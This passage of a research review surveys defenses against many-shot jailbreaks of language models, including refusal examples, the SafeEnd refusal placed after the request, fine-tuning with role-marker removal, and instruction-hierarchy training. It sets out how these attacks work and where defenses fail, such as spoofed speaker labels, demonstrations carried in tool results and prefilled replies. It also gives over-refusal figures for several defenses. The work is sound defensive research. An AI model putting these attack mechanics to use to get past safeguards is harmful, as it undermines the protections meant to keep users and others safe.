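Anil and colleagues tested this on a larger scale with Claude 2.0. They recorded the model's refusals of 20 harmful questions, checked them by hand, and placed them before many-shot attacks of 8 to 205 harmful demonstrations. The refusals lowered the longest attack's success rate only from 61% to 54%, while a written warning lowered it to 2%. Against shorter attacks, the refusals also helped a little and the warning helped a lot.

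The main text describes these as results for requests about deception, while the appendix describes 256 requests from every category of harm. The appendix is probably right. In the undefended tests with 205 examples, the rate was 72.7% for deception and averaged 59% over the four categories, and 61% is much closer to that average.

Those earlier tests also allow a rough estimate of each refusal's effect. The average success rate rose from 46% with 128 harmful examples to 59% with 205. At that pace, the twenty refusals undid the effect of the last 40 to 50 harmful examples, so each refusal offset a little more than two. The harmful examples still won because there were ten times as many of them. A developer could add more refusals, but Anil and colleagues consider it impractical to adjust a defense to the length of each attack.

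The test changed both the kind of text and its position, so the warning's success doesn't show that instructions protect better than examples. The warning had one part before the whole prompt and another after the final question, whereas all the refusals came at the start. In Wei and colleagues' tests against other attacks, two refusals did better than a written reminder that appeared only in the system message. Warnings may work much better at the end of a prompt than at the start, and so may refusals.

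Anil and colleagues left the warning's effect on ordinary use for later research. That effect could be large, since a different safety message made GPT-5.2 refuse many more harmless requests.

### One refusal after the request

SafeEnd, the defense that Chen and colleagues proposed in 2026, puts a protective example at the end of the prompt. It is always the same short exchange, in which a user asks how to get around a system's security checks and the assistant declines. Chen and colleagues tried it in three positions on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, against a many-shot attack and against Crescendo, an attack that works gradually over several turns:

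| Protective examples | Many-shot, HarmBench | Many-shot, AdvBench | Crescendo, HarmBench | Crescendo, AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5% | 74.8% | 77.0% | 86.2% |
| Older in-context defense | 55.0% | 65.0% | 66.0% | 75.0% |
| One, at the start | 58.0% | 69.0% | 71.5% | 80.3% |
| One, in the middle | 42.5% | 51.2% | 55.8% | 63.0% |
| One, after the request | 4.2% | 4.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

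For the many-shot attack on HarmBench, a single refusal example lowered the log-odds of success by 0.2 at the start, 0.9 in the middle and 3.7 after the request. The example was the same each time, so a theory based only on the number of examples cannot explain the difference. The older defense, which used ten refusals according to the paper's comparison of running times, did only slightly better than one refusal at the start.

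SafeEnd also remained effective as the number of harmful examples rose from 32 to 256. The attack success rate stayed below 4.2% on Llama, 3.5% on Qwen2.5-7B, 2.1% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.5% on DeepSeek-V3. Examples therefore do not simply cancel one another, since a single refusal still worked against eight times as many harmful ones.

Some of the reported reductions may be too large, because the undefended rates that Chen and colleagues list for 32 harmful examples match their peak rates for longer prompts. Qwen's undefended rate with 32 examples was only 22.0%, so SafeEnd probably reduced it by about 18 percentage points, not the reported 36. The comparison between positions is less affected, provided that all three tests used the same number of harmful examples.

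Models with very different undefended rates ended up close together:

| Model, many-shot attack on HarmBench | No defense | Older in-context defense | SafeEnd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 63.5% | 55.0% | 4.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 39.5% | 34.0% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.2% | 9.7% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.5% | 9.8% | 4.2% |

The remaining 4% or so is almost the same for all four models, so it may partly reflect mistakes by the model judge. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that automated judges can err in either direction.

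Placing a refusal immediately before every reply caused only a small measured increase in over-refusal. On the safe requests in XSTest, Llama's refusals rose from 9.0% to 9.2% and Qwen's from 19.3% to 19.7%. On OKTest, another set of harmless questions, Llama's rose from 8.0% to 8.4% and Qwen's doubled from 1.6% to 3.2%. MUSE, a defense that retrains the model, raised Llama's rate on XSTest to 28.0%. Chen and colleagues give no over-refusal figures for GPT-4o or Gemini. On their tests of general ability and long documents, no model's score fell by more than 0.7 points.

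### How does the user still get an answer?

SafeEnd puts another question and a refusal between the user's request and the model's reply. If someone asks for a bread recipe, the model reads the request, then a question about security checks, then a refusal to answer that question, with no instruction to return to the recipe.

Chen and colleagues print the exchange and say where it goes in the prompt, but do not explain what indicates which question the model should answer. They may put the whole exchange inside the user's message, so that the model treats it as part of a single request. Their published code may show whether they do.

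The layout matters because a model that ignored the user's request would give a harmless reply, which the judge would count as a failed attack. The scores on ordinary tasks are good evidence that this didn't happen, since a model that ignored the questions would fail nearly all of them. This assumes that Chen and colleagues used the same layout in both sets of tests.

Chen and colleagues tested two gradual attacks on four models and two sets of requests, and SafeEnd reduced the success rate to 0.0% in all 16 cases. Without a defense, one of these attacks had succeeded against GPT-4o on every AdvBench request, though on fewer than half of the HarmBench ones. SafeEnd let through about 4% of many-shot attacks, even though these had been much weaker against undefended GPT-4o. Perhaps a refusal interrupts a gradual attack before it can build on the model's previous replies, but the results don't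 show whether this happened.

The wording of the protective example may have helped against many-shot attacks. Its question opens with the same few words as every question in the harmful demonstrations, so the model may have treated the refusal as the latest case in the attacker's series. This resemblance can't be the whole explanation, because the same example also worked against gradual attacks, but the example could prove less effective in a test with more varied attacks.

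Chen and colleagues report no attack tuned to SafeEnd. Gradual attacks respond to the model's replies, but their designers did not develop them against this defense. Such tuning could make a large difference, since Wei and colleagues' refusal examples stopped nearly all transferred suffixes on Vicuna but only a minority of those tuned against them. SafeEnd uses one fixed example that anyone can read, so an attacker could prepare for it. Chen and colleagues call for tests against more adaptive attackers.

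They also did not try putting the refusal between the attacker's examples and the user's request. That would have shown whether the refusal must come after the request or only close to it, and it would have avoided the problem of which question the model should answer. Another useful control would be to put a harmless exchange after the request. If that also stopped the attack, the interruption would matter more than the refusal. All these results come from the team that designed the defense, so a test by other researchers would be valuable.

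### Does later text have more influence?

*What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?* (Dai and Patel, 2026) provides independent evidence about the effect of position. Dai and Patel mixed 32 harmful demonstrations with 32 harmless ones, in which an assistant helps with an ordinary request, and arranged them in five orders. They measured how often four open models complied with 1,404 harmful requests, using two random draws of demonstrations for each request.

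Three of the models complied most often when all the harmful demonstrations came last, next to the request. Compliance was 35 percentage points higher with them last than with them first for Gemma-4-31B, about 19 points higher for Llama-3.1-8B and about 13 for OLMo-3.1-32B. The fourth model, GPT-OSS-20B, resisted the attack in every order. Harmful demonstrations in the middle had about the same effect as those at the start, which suggests that nearness to the request matters more than exact position. In the label studies, predictions also favored whichever kind of label came last.

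This supports the idea that late text has more influence, but the harmless demonstrations were not refusals, and nothing followed the request in any of the orders. The differences were also much smaller than SafeEnd's. Even on Gemma, moving half the demonstrations changed compliance by 35 points, while moving one refusal on Llama changed attack success by about 54 points.

Early examples still had some effect. In a separate test, Dai and Patel put harmless demonstrations before a fixed number of harmful ones. This made Llama and Gemma less likely to comply with harmful requests, although the added examples were mostly unrelated to safety. According to their fitted formula, 32 harmless examples roughly halve the odds of compliance in these two models, assuming the formula uses natural logarithms. OLMo showed no significant change, and GPT-OSS-20B became slightly more likely to comply. Dai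 and Patel suggest that ordinary helpful exchanges can reinforce the character of a helpful and harmless assistant, but they leave open whether developers could use such examples as a defense.

Wang and colleagues argue the opposite, that text at the start of a prompt has an advantage. In the models they consider, every token can draw on the text before it, so the first tokens can affect all the later ones at every layer of the network. They did not test this advantage by moving the same text to different positions. Chen and colleagues did, and found that the start was the weakest position for a refusal.

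Examples of ordinary tasks seem to work best at the start of a prompt. *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt* (2025) tested the same five demonstrations in several positions and found that they reliably did better at the beginning of a prompt than late in it. With a small Llama 3 model on one set of summaries, 82.5% of outputs were better than those produced without examples when the demonstrations came at the start, compared with 27.5% when they came late. On another set of summaries, the share fell from 49% to 1%.

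These findings are compatible if a late example strongly influences the kind of response but helps little with its content. A model only has to begin with the right few words to refuse, but it must stay close to the article to summarize it well. A developer might therefore put task examples first and a refusal example last. That combination would need its own tests, because the refusal example could interfere with what the model learned from the task examples.

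### Who controls the last position?

In a hosted service, the company assembles the prompt, so it can add a protective example after the user's message, and the user can't write anything after that. Wei and colleagues mention this option, although they tested refusals only at the start of the prompt. The company can also clean the user's text before it reaches the model, a defense that Ackerman and Panickssery studied.

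The protective example's position is less secure when the attacker is a developer with API access, who can write every message in the conversation. The model's provider could still add a refusal after those messages, but this would also change the prompts of every honest customer. For example, a shop that uses the model to turn orders into database entries would have an unrelated refusal in its prompt just before each entry. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their example may interfere with an application's formatting or system message.

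Tool use also changes what comes last in the prompt. When an assistant opens a web page to answer a question, the page's contents come after the user's request, so any harmful demonstrations on it are closer to the reply than a refusal example added earlier. A service that relied on SafeEnd would presumably have to add the example again after each tool result. Chen and colleagues did not test this, and they list tool use among the situations that may involve other mechanisms.

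Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer controls the whole prompt and can leave the protective example out. They can also write the beginning of the model's reply, which comes after an example at the end of the prompt. In tests by Xue and colleagues, plain refusal examples gave little protection against this. A company that runs an open-weight model for its customers can still use a defense like SafeEnd, because its customers don't control the final prompt.

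## Can training make a model resist harmful examples and still learn from good ones?

Training seems able to make a small model resist prompts of up to 48 harmful examples and still learn from good ones. Ackerman and Panickssery trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct so that such attacks almost never worked, and the model still learned a harmless task from examples. In earlier experiments on Claude 2.0 family models, Anil and colleagues found that training only increased the number of examples an attacker needed.

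### Training that only delays the attack

Anil and colleagues measured how improbable harmful responses were at several stages of ordinary alignment training with supervised fine-tuning and with reinforcement learning. Both methods raised the intercept of the power law, so the model started further from a harmful response. But they didn't lower the exponent, so adding examples weakened the model's resistance as quickly as before.

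Reinforcement learning can also change how confident a model is in all its answers, which would shift the measured probabilities without making the model safer. Anil and colleagues checked this by adjusting the sampling temperature and found that such a change in confidence explained only a small part of the rise.

They then trained the model on the attack itself. Each prompt in the supervised data contained one to ten examples, the data covered every combination of harmful and harmless requests and responses, and the final response was always good. After up to about a billion tokens of this training, they tested the model with as many as 30 examples. The intercept had risen again, but the exponent had hardly changed.

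Reinforcement learning gave the same result on a smaller Claude 2.0 model. The researchers replaced the usual safety prompts with attacks of up to ten examples. Increasing the share of these attacks in the training, up to half, made no real difference, and the floor of the power law didn't shift significantly either.

A higher intercept multiplies the number of examples an attacker needs. That may be enough to protect a model that can read only short prompts, but an attacker can fit the extra examples into a long context window.

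After enough supervised training, examples of good responses, including protective demonstrations, no longer made a good response more probable. Harmful examples still made a harmful response more probable at nearly the original rate. The model had probably learned the good responses so well that more examples of them made no difference. The test used the same kinds of conversation as the training, so it doesn't show whether the model could still learn a new task from a prompt.

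### Removing role markers and fine-tuning

A company that hosts a model can delete role markers from a user's text before the model reads it. An invented exchange then no longer has the same tokens as a real one, but the user can still label the speakers in other ways. Anil and colleagues found that different labels changed the intercept on their insult task but not the slope. Over the first few exchanges, the model's internal representations of unfamiliar labels came to resemble those of the real user and assistant markers, which may explain this result.

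Ackerman and Panickssery combined marker removal with fine-tuning on about 4,000 examples. Some were attacks containing 8 to 49 answers to harmful requests or 8 to 65 insulting replies, after which the assistant refused or answered politely. Half of the attacks used the real role markers, and the other half put the invented exchange inside a user message with different labels. The rest of the examples were ordinary conversations and a few number puzzles that the model could solve only by learning from examples in the prompt.

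They tested 100 attacks from each of four sets, with 48 harmful examples per prompt in three sets and 28 in the other. Two of the sets came from the same sources as the training data, though the test requests were new. The table shows the share of responses that were inappropriate, averaged over two model judges:

| Test set | Original model | Markers removed | Fine-tuned | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
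| Harmful requests, source used in training | 45% | 1% | 2% | 2.5% |
| Harmful requests, second source | 29% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Harmful requests, third source | 21.5% | 0% | 4% | 0.5% |
| Insults, source used in training | 96.5% | 63.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% |

Removing the markers was enough to stop the attacks with harmful requests, but the model still insulted users in most cases. Fine-tuning stopped nearly everything without it. That matters for models people run on their own computers, where no host can clean the prompt. (Anyone with the weights can also undo the training, as Ackerman and Panickssery point out.)

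Removing the markers may protect larger models less. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect it worked partly because an 8-billion-parameter model is poor at interpreting unfamiliar labels. A more capable model might recognize the invented exchange as a conversation and continue it.

The judged responses can't show whether the combination is better than fine-tuning alone, because both rates are close to zero. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) is more informative, and the next table gives the slope of its logarithm. The reported values imply that this slope is the change per doubling of the number of examples. A negative slope means that more harmful examples make a harmful response more probable.

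| Test set | Original, markers removed | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned, markers removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, source used in training | −0.022 | −0.011 | −0.013 |
| Harmful requests, second source | −0.003 | +0.010 | +0.003 |
| Harmful requests, third source | −0.007 | +0.002 | +0.001 |
| Insults, source used in training | −0.013 | +0.001 | +0.005 |

Fine-tuning reduced the slope to about zero or reversed it in three of the four sets. In the first set it only halved the slope, even though the training data came from the same source. Combining fine-tuning with marker removal gave the highest final NLL in the other three sets, so removing markers still added some protection there.

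### When would the trained model fail?

The slope in the first set was still negative, so a long enough prompt should overcome the training. Ackerman and Panickssery projected that the fine-tuned model's average NLL per token would fall to 1.0, where they estimate failures begin on this set, at around 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens. That is about four times the 8,192-token context window they give for the model.

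The projection is very sensitive to small changes in the slope. A line starting from the value measured at 48 examples reaches 1.0 at about 240 or 480 examples, depending on which end of the slope's reported confidence interval we use.

The threshold is even less certain. With markers removed, the original model fell slightly below 1.0 at 48 examples, but the judges still approved 99% of its responses. If failures begin only below that value, they would start at thousands of examples on the same line. The line may also bend beyond the measured range, although Anil and colleagues saw no such change when they increased their attacks to hundreds of examples.

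A direct test should be possible, because Chen and colleagues ran attacks with up to 256 examples on the same Llama model when they tested their own defense. If the fine-tuned model failed at that length, the training would have increased the number of examples the attack needs on this set but not prevented it, since many current models can read far more than 32,000 tokens.

### What did the resistance cost?

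Ackerman and Panickssery tested whether the model could still learn from harmless examples by giving it a task with no written instructions, so it had to infer the rule. Each example paired a sequence of 16 ones and zeros with 16 words labeling each digit as odd or even. With 1 to 64 examples, the fine-tuned model did essentially as well as the original.

This evidence is encouraging but narrow. The training data included number puzzles to protect this ability, and the odd-or-even rule, unlike flipped labels, doesn't conflict with anything the model learned earlier. A better test for an insurance company would be to have the fine-tuned model sort claims into categories that differ from the usual ones.

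On OR-Bench, which measures over-refusal, the fine-tuned model refused significantly fewer harmless requests than the original, while its refusal rate on harmful ones stayed about the same or rose slightly. Retraining the same model with MUSE had the opposite effect.

The effects on conversation were mixed. The average MT-Bench score went from 7.85 to 7.73, a difference small enough to be chance. In long conversations, two model judges also compared the original and fine-tuned responses side by side:

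| Conversation and judge | Preferred fine-tuned | Preferred original |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals, second source, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 67% | 15% |
| Refusals, second source, GPT-4 | 70% | 11% |
| Ordinary chats, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22% | 53% |
| Ordinary chats, GPT-4 | 18% | 53% |

The fine-tuned model's refusals were more specific and offered more help. Its ordinary answers had fewer lists and less explanation, which probably made the judges prefer them less often. When the judges saw responses one at a time, they found no significant difference in appropriateness. Ackerman and Panickssery expect a larger and more varied set of ordinary conversations would reduce the change in style.

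### Why do the two studies disagree?

The amount of training probably isn't the reason. Anil and colleagues trained on up to about a billion tokens in their supervised experiment, while 4,000 prompts that each fit in an 8,192-token window contain at most 33 million tokens.

Prompt length is a more likely explanation. Anil and colleagues trained on at most ten examples and tested on up to 30, so their model had to handle prompts up to three times as long as those in training. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on up to 49 harmful answers and tested on 48. Their results show that the training works on new sources of harmful requests, but not whether it works on longer prompts.

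For suffix attacks such as GCG, which don't rely on harmful demonstrations, training on short attacks can protect a model against longer ones. In *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025) argue from a much simplified model that training on suffixes of length proportional to √M is enough to resist suffixes of length M. In tests on five real models, training on 20-token suffixes cut the success of attacks with suffixes of up to 120 tokens by at least 30%.

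If demonstrations followed the same rule as suffixes, training on ten might protect against roughly a hundred. Anil and colleagues' results are evidence against this, since the exponent was still high in tests with at most 30. Suffixes and demonstrations probably affect a model differently, so the result for one may not apply to the other.

Another explanation, from Ackerman and Panickssery, attributes the flatter slope to the attacks in their training data that used varied speaker labels. They report that without these attacks, the protection didn't extend beyond the training set. The varied labels may have made the model learn to recognize the harmful pattern in general instead of memorizing one layout.

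Model size could also matter. Larger Claude models had steeper slopes on the insult task, so flattening the slope may be harder in a large model than in one with 8 billion weights. Researchers could separate these explanations by training copies of one large model on either short or long attacks, with and without varied labels, and testing each copy on several hundred examples.

### Should an example's source determine its weight?

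A model could resist harmful examples and still learn from useful ones by weighting examples according to who supplied them. The insurance company's sorted claims, for instance, would carry the developer's authority.

The source of examples doesn't always determine whether a model should follow them. A user might paste in fifty product descriptions and ask for another in the same style, or paste in fifty answers to harmful requests and ask for one more. The model should follow only the first set, though both come from the user. A sensible rule would be to give an example no more authority than an instruction to the same effect from the same person. Under this rule, a user's examples could set a writing style but couldn't authorize dangerous instructions, because the same is true of the user's direct requests.

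Ackerman and Panickssery's training seems to have taught the model to judge examples by content more than by source. The number puzzles and half of the invented harmful exchanges both appeared inside user messages, but the model was trained to follow the puzzles and reject the harmful pattern. The other half used the real role markers, which made the harmful replies look like the assistant's own, and the model still learned to reject them.

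The researchers also tried marking the source of the text directly, by adding one signal to the model's internal activity for user text and another for assistant text. After training, the model could pick out the assistant's words from a random mixture, but this skill didn't carry over to refusing many-shot attacks. None of the versions reliably did better than fine-tuning alone.

Developers have had more success training models to rank instructions by source. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to make GPT-5-Mini follow OpenAI's ranking of messages more reliably. The tasks, such as keeping a password secret, were simple enough for a program to check. A second model wrote messages meant to make GPT-5-Mini break the higher-ranking instruction and revised them as GPT-5-Mini improved.

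| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average success at following the higher-ranking instruction, 16 tests | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| Tasks on which paid human attackers succeeded | 36.2% | 11.7% |
| Harmless requests handled correctly, tasks like those in training | 79% | 100% |
| Harmless requests handled correctly, a separate test | 91% | 90% |
| Science questions answered correctly | 83% | 83% |
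| Chats in which a judge preferred it to OpenAI's o1 | 71% | 66% |

The human attackers could revise their attempts, and they made more against the trained model, about 52 per task compared with 33. The model also gave fewer unsafe responses when the system message contained a safety policy, even though the training included no requests for dangerous information.

To prevent over-refusal, some training tasks presented harmless requests that looked forbidden and counted refusals as failures. Without these tasks, the average score on the over-refusal tests fell from 95.0% to 83.1%. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) also uses reinforcement learning, to make models reason about conflicts between system and user messages, but Guo and colleagues consider its training data more likely to cause over-refusal.

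It is unclear whether this training would help against harmful demonstrations, because a demonstration needn't contain an instruction. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) defines an instruction as the smallest natural-language command that influences a model's behavior. A list of questions and answers may contain no command from the attacker except the final request. A model trained to settle conflicts between commands might therefore detect no conflict until that request, after the examples have influenced it.

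*Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) uses a broader definition, in which any message can act as an instruction if it conveys, in context, an expectation about how the model should behave. A series of harmful replies conveys such an expectation. The paper also gives conversation history a separate rank, below the user's message and above tool outputs. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) has five levels but none for history. A rank for history would define how much authority a model should give its earlier replies, whether real or invented.

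A search found no reports of how often harmful demonstrations succeed against models trained to rank instructions in any of these ways. The training also depends on the model's ability to tell where text came from, which *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* identified as a weakness.

### Training on worked cases

Some safety training uses a short rule and worked cases to teach a model how to judge requests. Jin and colleagues compared this with training on plain refusals and on detailed written rules, using about 500 harmful requests for each method. Models trained with rules or cases learned to reason about a request before responding. The researchers also developed a reinforcement-learning version that penalized harmful answers and rewarded refusals only if the model gave its reasoning.

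PAIR had these success rates on StrongREJECT. Where Jin and colleagues give exact figures, the last two columns show the share of safe XSTest requests that the model did not refuse.

| Training | PAIR, Llama-3-8B | PAIR, Deepthought-8B | Safe requests answered, Llama | Safe requests answered, Deepthought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 44.4% | 84.0% | 88.0% | 88.8% |
| Plain refusals | 37.1% | 51.4% | – | – |
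| Written rules | 38.0% | 79.9% | – | – |
| Short rule and cases | 30.5% | 78.6% | 85.2% | 86.6% |
| Short rule and cases, reinforcement learning | 20.4% | 76.2% | 89.1% | 91.2% |

On Llama, training with cases gave the best protection, and the reinforcement-learning version also made the model slightly less likely to refuse harmless requests. On Deepthought, training with plain refusals protected the model far better than training with cases, but Jin and colleagues report that it also made the model refuse many harmless requests. Scores on mathematics, reasoning and general knowledge hardly changed after training with cases.

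Putting a short rule and cases in Llama-3-8B's prompt had made PAIR attacks much more successful, whereas training the model on reasoning based on such cases made them less successful. Training let the model practice that reasoning beforehand, and the later tests needed no extra safety text.

Jin and colleagues tested PAIR and a persuasion-based attack, neither of which relies on harmful demonstrations. Training on cases might also help against such demonstrations if it teaches a model to judge the final request on its merits, whatever came before it. Testing this would require adding many-shot prompts to the evaluation, and ideally to the training cases.
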